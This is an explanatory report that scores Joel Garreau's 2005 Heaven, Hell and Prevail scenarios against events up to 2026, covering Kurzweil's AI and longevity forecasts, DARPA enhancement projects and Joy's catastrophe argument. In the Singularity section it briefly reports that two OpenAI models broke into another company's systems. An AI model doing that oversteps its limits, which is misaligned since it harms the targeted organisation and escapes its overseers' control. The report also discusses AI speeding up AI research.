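# Joel Garreau's "Radical Evolution": the Heaven, Hell and Prevail scenarios compared with events since 2005

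## The book, its three scenarios and how they can be checked

Doubleday published *Radical Evolution*, a book of reportage about human enhancement and artificial intelligence by the American journalist Joel Garreau, in May 2005. Garreau was then a reporter and editor at The Washington Post and a long-time member of Global Business Network, a firm that pioneered scenario planning. His earlier books were about places. *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981) divided the continent into nine cultures, and *Edge City* (1991) described the new commercial centres growing outside the old downtowns.

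The book sets out three futures and gives each a principal spokesman. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, speaks for the Heaven Scenario, in which technology brings superhuman intelligence and conquers disease, poverty and perhaps death, largely without human steering. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, speaks for the Hell Scenario, in which the same technologies lead to catastrophe or extinction. Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who gave virtual reality its name, speaks for the Prevail Scenario, in which people shape what technology does to them. Garreau gave rough dates and lists of observable signs for the scenarios, so they can be compared with events since 2005.

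### The hypotheses and the four technologies

In his opening chapter, *The Future of Human Nature*, Garreau hypothesizes that humanity is undergoing exponential change, that this change is unprecedented, and that it is transforming human nature. He cares most about the third hypothesis. He argues that fire, farming, cities and antibiotics all changed the world around people, whereas engineers have now begun to target minds, memories, metabolisms and children.

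He calls the technologies responsible GRIN, for genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre). He groups them because he expects each to speed up the others. In the second chapter, *Be All You Can Be*, he gives the human genome as one example of the pace. People in 1985 thought decoding it would take until 2010 or 2020, but researchers had done it by 2001.

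In the late 1990s, Garreau kept hearing that the internet was the biggest thing since the printing press, or since fire, yet the decade's politics seemed dull to him. The project began with this puzzle. His explanation was that culture lags behind invention. Television, missiles and mainframe computers were already present in the placid 1950s, but the upheaval came in the 1960s, and he saw the same pattern in the 1920s and 1930s. He concluded that a cultural revolution was due. He didn't say how long the lag lasts, but it is about a decade in both of his examples.

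### The Curve

The Curve is Garreau's name for exponential technological change, which he models on Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips was doubling about every year. People now usually put the doubling time at one and a half to two years and apply the law loosely to computing power in general. Garreau used eighteen months. The biologist James Bradley reports in *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century* (2007) that Garreau counted nearly thirty doublings so far, and thirty doublings multiply a quantity by about a billion.

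Such a process makes the recent past a poor guide to the future. Something that stood at 1 in 1990 and doubles every eighteen months reaches 1,024 in 2005, after ten doublings. An observer who expects the next fifteen years to add as much as the last fifteen will guess about 2,050 for 2020. The doubling rule gives 1,048,576, roughly 500 times more.

Garreau gives a rule of thumb along these lines. Some people claim, he writes, that the last twenty years are a guide to at most the next eight, and the last fifty to the next fourteen. The first of these figures follows from a simple model. Suppose the pace of change doubles every D years. The next F years will then hold as much change as the past P years when

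F = D × log₂(2 − 2^(−P/D))

If the doubling time D is ten years and the past period P is twenty, the future period F that brings equal change is 8.1 years, which matches the figure Garreau gives. If P is fifty, F is 9.8, well short of his fourteen. F reaches fourteen only if D is about fifteen years, but then the next ten years would bring as much change as the last twenty. The two figures therefore do not belong to the same curve. This is a small slip, since Garreau credits both figures to unnamed others and hedges them, but any dated forecast drawn from The Curve is sensitive in the same way to the choice of doubling time. Over fifteen years, doubling every eighteen months gives a thousandfold gain, while doubling every two years gives about a 180-fold gain. Garreau reports in the sixth chapter, *Prevail*, that Kurzweil reckoned the value of software doubles only every six years, which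 would give a gain of less than sixfold over the same period.

The Curve also includes a much bolder claim, that exponential growth spreads from computing to the rest of GRIN. Bradley thought Garreau plainly believed this, but countered that objective data existed only for information technology. Garreau does give a longer history, which Curtis Thompson, a professor of religion, relays in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (2007). In that history, 4,000 years passed from the invention of writing to the Roman Empire, 1,800 more to the Industrial Age, 169 to the moon landing and another 20 to the Information Age. The intervals shrink, but whoever draws up such a list chooses the milestones, and recent ones come to mind more easily than ancient ones, so the series is much weaker evidence than a count of transistors.

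Bradley made the related complaint that Garreau had, with a few exceptions, interviewed visionaries rather than the laboratory scientists who know how long a modest discovery takes and how much longer clinical trials and regulators add. Bradley expected a slow build-up of nearly imperceptible changes in genetics and cell biology, which amounts to a rival forecast from a specialist two years after the book appeared.

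### Scenarios as distinct from predictions

Garreau's method, scenario planning, came from his years around Global Business Network. Planners write a small set of plausible, contrasting stories about the future and test their decisions against each one. The French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military took up the method in the 1950s, and Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). In *Plotting Your Scenarios* (1998), Schwartz and Ogilvy, who co-founded Global Business Network, describe scenarios as closer to hypotheses than to predictions.

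A scenario exercise usually has four working parts:

- Predetermined elements are developments already so far along that they turn up in every story.
- Critical uncertainties are the open questions on which the stories divide. The Medical College of Wisconsin's *Scenario Planning Tool*, adapted from the firm's guide for nonprofits, has planners rank the forces at work by importance and by uncertainty, then keep the two or three that score high on both.
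- Embedded assumptions are beliefs that people in the room hold without having examined them. In *Prevail* Garreau gives a way to spot one: somebody says "Oh, that can't happen."
- Early warning signs are events that would suggest a given story has begun.

Scenarios can be useful without being correct forecasts, as a case summarised by Chermack and colleagues shows. In 2005, the year Garreau's book came out, the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a planning team wrote three scenarios that allowed for commercial and international space capabilities. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006, they replaced the scenarios with their own, based on the old assumptions. The arguments continued, and over time the centre moved towards alliances and partnerships with industry.

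In the box that ends the Prevail chapter, Garreau writes "Few" under predetermined elements and lists two critical uncertainties: whether the curves of technological change will keep accelerating smoothly, and whether a smooth curve in technology will produce a smooth curve in human culture.

Garreau describes his scene at an elite law school about fifteen years in the future, where enhanced students outpace the rest, as a picture of what the world could be like if some of the engineering then receiving funds worked, not as a prediction. He expects the future to combine all the stories people can construct about it. In *Prevail*, he calls it dangerously wrong to assign probabilities to scenarios and ignore the ones that seem unlikely, because improbable, high-impact events such as Pearl Harbor are the ones that shock.

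That last argument is a sound reason not to ignore unlikely futures, but a weaker reason to avoid probabilities, since a person can put a 3% chance on a catastrophe and still prepare for it. Forecasters normally check themselves by comparing stated chances with results, so about a fifth of the events they rated at 20% should happen. Garreau's scenarios can't be checked this way because he gave no probabilities.

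Garreau's subjects and his publisher were less cautious than he was about making predictions. In a 2015 essay, *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*, Garreau complained that many advocates of Heaven and Hell present legitimate scenarios as "stone-cold predictions." In its description of the 2006 paperback, the publisher promised readers that enhancements would enter everyday life over the next fifteen years. It is therefore fair to judge Kurzweil and Joy on the dates they forecast, and Garreau only on whether he picked the right things to watch.

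### What can be scored

The book's dates, early warning signs and assumptions about what causes what are definite enough to compare with events. Chapters 1, 2 and 6 are free on Garreau's website. For the chapters on The Curve, Heaven and Hell, this report takes its wording from quotations in reviews. Bradley and Thompson give page numbers for theirs.

The main dates are these, counting from 2005 and taking a generation as 20 to 30 years.

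| Expectation | Garreau's window | Window closes |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced students at elite law schools | "a decade and a half" | about 2020 |
| Greater-than-human intelligence | "before 2030" | end of 2029 |
| Hell: humanity meets a catastrophic end | "25 years or so" | about 2030 |
| Heaven: something far grander replaces humanity | "two generations" | about 2045 to 2065 |

By December 2026 only the first window has closed. The dates for some of the book's smaller markers have also passed, including one that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge set for 2012 to 2015 about how people would be producing software. For the larger outcomes, most of the available evidence must come from the warning signs.

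Those signs vary in quality. A useful sign is much more likely to appear if its scenario is coming than if it is not. *The Future of Humankind* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's review of the book for Scientific American, quotes one of the signs for Heaven, that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage. (The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence improves itself faster than people can follow.) A phrase can catch on because the thing it describes is coming, because a book sold well, or because people are frightened of what it describes. Suppose the phrase had a 90% chance of spreading if Heaven were near and an 80% chance if it were not. Its spread would then multiply the odds on Heaven by 0.9/0.8, an increase of only one eighth. One of the signs for Hell, that almost unimaginably bad things are destroying large parts of the human race or the biosphere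 at an accelerating pace, could be confirmed only when it was too late to serve as an early warning.

The causal assumptions are harder to date but distinguish the scenarios better. According to *Prevail*, Heaven and Hell both assume that enough logic and evidence will let people project human destiny reliably. In 2015, Garreau called both stories technodeterministic, mirror images that map the smooth line of Moore's Law onto the human race, one upward and the other downward. Prevail assumes that even if technology follows a smooth curve, human fortunes will not. Garreau's example is the Malthusians, who projected that industrial development would lead to starvation, when the problem turned out to be obesity.

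Each expectation gets one of four verdicts. It is **met** if it happened in the sense Garreau or his subject evidently intended, by the date given or, if there is no date, by December 2026. It is **partly met** if a substantial part of it happened, or if it happened late or to far fewer people than the text implies. It is **not met** if its date passed without it happening, or if it is an undated sign that has not appeared. It **cannot be judged** if its deadline has not yet passed or its wording is too loose for any event to settle it. Humanity's survival to 2026 therefore doesn't count against the Hell scenario, whose deadline is about 2030.

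### Where the scenarios overlap

Within weeks of the book's publication, Bostrom wrote that the scenarios "are not very carefully delineated" and that it is unclear whether Garreau means all of them as separate possibilities. This is the most serious difficulty in comparing them with later events. Bostrom lists five scenarios, because the book also has a Curve Scenario, in which exponential progress in computing spreads to neighbouring fields, and a Singularity Scenario, in which that progress produces a self-improving intelligence before 2030. Publishers Weekly counted four, and Garreau promises "at least three" in his opening chapter.

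The counts differ because some scenarios are premises of others. The Curve leads to the Singularity, which could lead to Heaven or Hell. Hell combines different fears, as Bostrom also noted. Joy feared direct threats to human survival, such as bioterrorism, while Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, feared a subtler loss of human dignity. The loss Kass feared could easily happen without the disasters Joy feared.

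This rules out picking a winner by adding up points for each scenario. A machine more intelligent than any human, arriving in 2028, would support Kurzweil and Joy equally. It would not refute Lanier, who accepts that exponential processes are at work and disputes only where they lead. Garreau's remark that the future combines all the stories makes scoring even harder, since it implies that everyone should have expected a mixed record.

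The objection is much weaker against single claims. Whether enhanced students filled the law schools by 2020 is a question of fact, whichever scenario the claim belongs to. The objection is also weaker against the causal assumptions, because they contradict each other on whether the course of technology is enough to project what becomes of people. Prevail is harder to check because Garreau allows it unlimited versions and assigns it no path, so almost any future with people still in charge would fit. The only firm test is the list of warning signs, which Garreau drew up while, as Thompson observed, favouring Prevail himself.

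Thompson also thought the three scenarios were incomplete. He wanted two more chapters, "Flounder" and "Limit", because people often choose selfishly and there are limits to what they can do. If he was right, all three scenarios could match events poorly.

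## Heaven: Kurzweil's superhuman machines and enhanced bodies against the record

Heaven is the easiest of the three scenarios to check, because Ray Kurzweil has published dates for it and hardly moved them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a human. In *The Singularity Is Near*, published a few months after Garreau's book, he put the Singularity at about 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

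### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil's argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new chips. He treats Moore's Law as part of a trend that began with electromechanical calculators in the 1880s and will continue after the transistor is replaced. The trend has held so far. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling about every sixteen months, slightly faster than the eighteen months Garreau used.

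He then argues that biology is becoming an information technology too, so medicine should improve at the pace of computing once researchers can read genes cheaply and simulate proteins on a computer. In the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of their brains to computers in the cloud, and by 2045 to have extended their minds many millions of times over. He also expects the most diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around 2030, when each year of medical progress adds at least a year to the life they have left. In his account, none of this depends on a particular invention, because if one approach stalls, cheaper computing makes the next one affordable.

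In Garreau's Heaven scenario, the good outcome arrives largely without people guiding it. Kurzweil was more guarded in 2024, writing that the good outcome depends on people meeting scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, and that human survival is in question if they fail.

Kurzweil's past record gives some idea of how far to trust his dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86 percent, and that some independent estimates were much lower. Stuart Armstrong made one of the more systematic checks in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), splitting the 1999 book's forecasts for 2019 into about a hundred statements for volunteers to grade. They marked more than half as plainly false, a worse result than in Armstrong's earlier check of the forecasts for 2009. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that by 2019 people would routinely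 use virtual-reality displays built into glasses and contact lenses. He has been much better at forecasting the price of computing than how people would use it.

### The machines

Language models have passed an easy form of the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges type to a person and a program side by side for five minutes and then choose the human. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a shy young person who knew internet culture well, and 36% of the time without that instruction. Kurzweil has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a machine will pass a harder version, whose rules include two-hour interviews with each of three judges.

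Kurzweil himself points out that a machine would fail the test if it showed that it could solve any mathematics problem instantly. By the time a machine passes, he argues, it must be hiding abilities well beyond most people's.

The time horizon measures those abilities more directly. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates it by giving people and models the same tasks. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They also reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, one-fifth that of the Curve in Garreau's book.

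The estimates are noisy, however. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about twelve, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. November's estimate of 27 hours was close to Cotra's first guess, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

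A larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble ordinary work. A computer can check their answers, which is rarely true of work in an office or a laboratory. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon for the best model on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about twelve minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. When Naam compared similar models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

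METR itself also reports, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

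Mathematics is the strongest evidence for Kurzweil, since proofs can be checked and the problems had defeated experts for decades. 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026), a Chinese news article from July, lists several results from the preceding months. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem about points in the plane. In July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The article also lists an April breakthrough on a problem Paul Erdős posed about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another.

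Yet Kurzweil said on Science Friday that his 2029 forecast meant a computer that can do basically anything a human can, and by that standard AI models still fall short on some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

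In an interview reported in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil said that 2026 would bring many things that "remind us of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without convincing people that it had arrived. That is a fair description of December 2026. His 2029 forecast cannot be judged yet, but it looks far more plausible than it did to most of his critics in 2005.

### "The Singularity" in common usage

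Garreau listed the spread of the phrase "The Singularity" as a warning sign for Heaven. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity." Two days later the word appeared in a mainstream American headline, ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). 新智元 had already used the Chinese term in a headline. The sign is **met**, but it is weak evidence for Heaven because Altman was speaking days after two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems.

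Altman's claim is much harder to accept. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue in *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that current models don't meet Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, because they neither exceed human intelligence nor improve themselves. A model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the one that broke into the other company learned nothing from doing it.

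The point about fixed settings is correct but proves less than they suggest, because a model can also help its makers build the next one, which is all Kurzweil's argument needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this loop inside the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, each generation of tools is helping to build the next, as Kurzweil said it would, though people still direct the work.

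### The law school of 2020

The other half of the Heaven scenario is about enhanced bodies. In the law-school scene of *The Future of Human Nature*, a daughter home for the holidays tries to describe her enhanced classmates. They have total recall, read books in minutes, go a week or more without sleep, and share thoughts over any distance with no visible equipment. One of them has been vaccinated against pain and, after a fall, stops her knee bleeding by concentrating on it.

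Most of these details come from projects at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which Garreau visited in 2002 and 2003. He wrote in *Be All You Can Be* that "unquestionably" not all the projects would work, and that most had a time frame of five to ten years. But the law-school scene shows them all working at once. If five such projects each had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be one in 32.

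The table separates repair, which brings sick or injured people closer to normal, from enhancement, which takes healthy people beyond it. The verdicts apply to enhancement, because that is what Garreau's book is about.

| Expectation | Repair | Enhancement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total recall | Experimental implants raised memory scores in some epilepsy patients | None | Not met |
| A week without sleep | Drugs for narcolepsy | Stimulants delay sleep but do not replace it | Not met |
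| Silent messaging | Implants turn some paralysed people's brain signals into text or speech | None | Not met |
| Vaccination against pain | An arthritis drug reached late trials and failed on safety | None | Not met |
| 300 pull-ups instead of 80 | None | No public evidence of success | Not met |
| Regrown limbs | Success in frogs only | None | Not met |
| Gene doping before the 2008 Olympics | Gene therapy for some diseases | No confirmed case | Not met |
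| Drugs that conquer fat | Large, lasting weight loss in people with obesity | Some people without obesity take them too | Partly met |
| Choosing children's traits | Embryo screening for inherited disease | Companies sell screening for height and intelligence, with small gains | Partly met |
| Radical life extension | Slow gains in life expectancy | None | Cannot be judged until about 2030 |

### What became of the DARPA projects

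The book's main example was Belle, an owl monkey at Duke University. Researchers placed fine wires beside neurons in the part of her brain that plans movement, and her signals drove one robotic arm nearby and another 600 miles away at MIT. Michael Goldblatt, who ran the DARPA office responsible, hoped such work might one day let his daughter Gina, who has cerebral palsy, control machines with her thoughts and perhaps walk. Cyberkinetics, a company that grew out of this research, put its first implant into a paralysed man in 2004, and he learned to move a computer cursor by thinking. The company ran out of money within a few years, but university researchers carried on with its device, BrainGate. *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes an implant that decoded the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease with about 97% accuracy.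 Elon Musk's company Neuralink began implanting its own device in January 2024 and had reached a dozen people by September 2025. All of these recipients had lost movement or speech. Brain surgery is a reasonable risk for them, but hardly for a law student who can already communicate by text message.

The pain vaccine got further than most. Rinat Neuroscience, a Californian company with early DARPA funding, was developing an antibody against lingering pain. Garreau explained in *Enhancing the Warriors* (2005) that it soaks up nerve growth factor, a molecule needed to transmit the pain of swelling and inflammation. The sharp warning pain of touching a hot stove travels by another pathway and would remain. Pfizer bought Rinat in 2006 and tested the antibody, by then called tanezumab, on thousands of people with arthritis and back pain. It relieved pain, but some patients' joints deteriorated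 rapidly, and in 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted most of the trials, which later resumed. In 2021 the FDA's advisers voted 19 to 1 that the proposed safety plan would not make the benefits outweigh the risks, and Pfizer and its partner Eli Lilly gave up on the drug. DARPA had wanted it for healthy soldiers, who would have had much less to gain from it than the patients did.

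DARPA wanted soldiers who could go without sleep, and backed work at Wake Forest University on ampakines, drugs meant to reverse the chemical effects of sleep deprivation. One of them, CX717, helped tired monkeys, but Wesensten, Reichardt and Balkin (2007) then gave it to people working simulated night shifts and found no benefit. Defense One's *Engineering Humans for War*, a 2015 look back at the programmes, mentions tests of the existing drug modafinil and calls the status of the super-soldier projects "murky", since DARPA keeps its riskiest work secret. Some projects may therefore have succeeded in secret, but that would not match the law-school scene, in which students buy the technology on the open market.

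The pull-ups were Joe Bielitzki's goal, and he wanted to improve the mitochondria that power muscle cells. In his 2002 speech *Enhancing Human Performance*, he said DARPA would probably measure success by a total ban from the International Olympic Committee. No such ban followed. A more modest idea on DARPA's list, a glove that cools the blood, had more success. Stanford University reported in 2012 that within six weeks one user had gone from 180 pull-ups in a session to more than 620. However, he rested between sets, and nobody had altered his cells.

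The limb project began from the fact that a tadpole can regrow its tail while an adult frog cannot regrow a leg. In 2022, researchers at Tufts and Harvard reported in *Science Advances* that adult frogs had regrown working, though imperfect, legs after a day's exposure to five drugs. This is progress on the original question, but still far from regrowing a human arm. Sports officials have not yet announced a confirmed case of gene doping, although one may have gone undetected.

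### Changes from outside DARPA

The biggest change to healthy-looking bodies since 2005 came from diabetes research. Bielitzki told Garreau that enabling soldiers to live off their stored fat would transform the weight-loss industry. The drugs that transformed it work mainly by reducing appetite. *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults with Overweight or Obesity* (Wilding et al., 2021) reported an average weight loss of 14.9% over 68 weeks, against 2.4% on a placebo. By late 2025, about one American adult in eight was taking a drug of this type, according to the health research group KFF.

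Embryo screening has spread, but its effects are much smaller than those Garreau imagined. He asked what parents would do if offered 200 extra points on a child's SAT, the American college entrance test. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points, a sixth of a standard deviation, which is equivalent to fewer than 40 SAT points. Better genetic data should raise the figure, but a couple can choose only among the embryos they have. Editing embryos could in principle do more, but most countries restrict it.

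Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79.0 in 2024, a gain of only about one month per year, whereas escape velocity would require twelve. Olshansky and colleagues (2024), in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, found that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. These figures show no trend toward escape velocity by about 2030, Kurzweil's date, but they don't refute his prediction because they could not yet reflect a breakthrough made last year.

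### Bradley's objection

Bradley forecast gradual biological change because laboratory work is slow and genes are complex. When researchers disable a mouse gene with a known, vital function, the mouse often shows no defect, probably because other genes take over. Disabling a different gene can alter seemingly unrelated parts of the body. Bradley concluded that, with a few exceptions, changing one or a few genes would not be a safe or realistic way to cure disease or enhance people in the foreseeable future.

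Later research supports him on enhancement. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) linked more than 12,000 variants to height, so no single edit will make a child much taller. Medical researchers have found some of the exceptions he allowed for. In 2023, regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease by editing one site in a patient's blood stem cells.

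He was less right that the public would hardly notice the changes. The FDA approved the first drug in semaglutide's class in April 2005, a month before Garreau's book appeared, and approved semaglutide itself for weight loss in 2021. The laboratory and clinical work in between was slow, much as Bradley described, but within a few years anyone could see the change.

Bradley, who claimed expertise only in biology, also thought that laboratory scientists would have lowered readers' expectations of "strong artificial intelligence". Those lower expectations would have misled readers about AI.

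### Why machines and bodies diverged

Kurzweil was partly right that biology would become an information technology. By his figures, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about 33,000-fold, roughly three times the gain in computing power per dollar since 2005. But sequencing only reads the genome, and altering bodies safely has long been getting more expensive. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950.

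Much of the difference lies in how quickly researchers in each field can learn from mistakes. An AI model can attempt a mathematics or programming problem, have a computer check the answer and try again, millions of times. Newsroom America attributes AI's gains in those two subjects to this kind of training. Pfizer needed years and thousands of patients to learn how tanezumab affected joints, and the harm could not be corrected as easily as a software fault. Engineers also designed computers to be understood and modified, whereas the overlapping genes that Bradley described are a product of evolution. Regulators weigh a drug's risks against the disease it treats, which makes it harder to win approval for a drug meant for healthy people, such as a law student who wants a better memory.

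AI has begun to speed up the early stages of drug development. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of a drug that Insilico Medicine designed with AI for a fatal lung disease. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients. Insilico took about eighteen months to get from a biological target to a candidate drug, then about four more years to reach this mid-stage result.

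Kurzweil also expects simulation to shorten the clinical stage, and his forecasts for the body now depend on this. To replace trials in patients, a simulation would have to satisfy regulators that it can predict side effects nobody yet understands, such as the joint damage from tanezumab. Without such simulations, a drug entering human trials in 2026 would normally reach the market in the 2030s, after his date for longevity escape velocity.

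## Hell: Joy's warning of catastrophe by about 2030 against the record

Bill Joy took much of his picture of the future from Kurzweil. They met at a technology conference in 1998, and Joy came away thinking that intelligent robots might soon be possible. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which Wired published in April 2000, he accepted Kurzweil's forecast of exponential growth but drew a much darker conclusion. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months, the same rate Garreau later used.

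### Joy's argument

Joy's argument starts with self-replication. A virus, or a robot or microscopic machine designed to copy itself, could spread harm far beyond the original act, whereas a bomb explodes once and a factory has to make the next one. Joy explained this to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (2000), comparing a self-copying robot to a wild species such as the rabbit.

He then asked who could cause such harm. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, so only governments have built them. The Register (2000) reported that Joy ranked genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as more dangerous because they had no such requirements. He expected the barrier to entry to fall and eventually disappear as these fields came to depend on computation. He was less worried about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with a disastrous result that nobody foresaw.

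Joy also distrusted defences, because a defender has to stop every virus, including unknown ones, while an attacker needs only one to get through. He told Walker that this would take something like a perfect immune system, which he called impossible. He also thought technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture, too fast for existing institutions to manage.

If nearly anyone can start a process that nobody can stop, the only reliable protection is to keep people from learning how. Joy called this relinquishment. Thompson quotes the proposal from Garreau's book as "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and an international convention banned in 1972. According to Markoff (2000), Joy challenged scientists to rethink their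 ethical standards and step back from research that might threaten the human species.

The case for relinquishment depends on the claims about access and defence. It is weaker if dangerous work stays difficult, because governments can then watch the few people able to do it. It is also weaker if imperfect defences still save most people, since an attack could then be terrible without ending humanity.

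### The fear for dignity and democracy

Garreau included a very different worry in the same chapter. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature. According to Bradley, he thought cloning, slower ageing and genetic enhancement would endanger liberal democracy by altering that nature. Fukuyama imagined wealthy parents screening embryos so routinely that a young person's looks and intelligence would reveal their social class. Leon Kass feared for human dignity even when treatments worked and people chose them freely. In *Enough* (2003), the writer Bill McKibben argued that a child engineered to run fast could never be sure that a victory was her own.

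Bostrom complained in Scientific American that Garreau mixed these fears with Joy's. The distinction matters for scoring because the same event can confirm one set of fears but not the other. A safe, popular treatment that made children more intelligent would not confirm Joy's fears, but it would alarm Kass.

The outcome Fukuyama described had not occurred by December 2026. Companies sell embryo screening for intelligence, but the likely gains are too small for anyone to guess a child's social class from them. Genetic enhancement has caused none of the many troubles democracies have had since 2005. However, these writers set no deadline, and better screening could still prove them right.

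### Pathogens

Covid-19 is the closest thing to Joy's catastrophe since the book appeared. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The virus spread around the world from a single city within months, which supports his point about replication. Whether the pandemic supports the rest of his argument depends on where the virus came from.

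The origin of Covid-19 is still unresolved. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or escaped during research in the same city. A WHO advisory group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary information. Earlier that year the CIA had judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence. A leak would be close to the well-meant accident that Joy feared, although it would have come from an established laboratory rather than a newcomer with a computer. An animal origin would provide almost no evidence about GRIN technologies.

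The same uncertainty has delayed the settlement of a public bet. The astronomer Martin Rees, who also appears in Garreau's Hell chapter, predicted that one act of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet against him in 2017, and UnHerd gives the stake as $400. In the definitions Ostertag quotes, bioerror means something that has the effect of a terror attack but happens by accident, and casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment.

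Covid-19 easily passed the numerical threshold, with more than a million recorded deaths in the second half of 2020 alone, but commentators disagreed about whether it met the bet's other terms. An opinion article in The Star, *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021), declared Rees the winner. Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both Rees and Pinker, expected Rees to lose and thought that would be the wrong result. In June 2021, Rees discussed whether it was time to decide the bet in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). The deadline had passed, but the bet was unsettled. Rees's prediction cannot be judged while the origin of the virus is unknown.

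Rees also argued, in a claim that is easier to test, that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. Suppose a million people could, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be about 63% each year, and the chance of six years without one would be only about 1 in 400. No known attack of that kind has happened. Either far fewer people have the ability than Rees expected, or those who have it are extremely unlikely to use it.

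Joy's claim about defence also looks too strong. Regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested Covid vaccines within a year of the outbreak. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14 to 20 million deaths in their first year of use. They greatly reduced the damage, although they didn't stop the virus from spreading and were far from a perfect immune system. A deliberately designed pathogen might be harder to counter.

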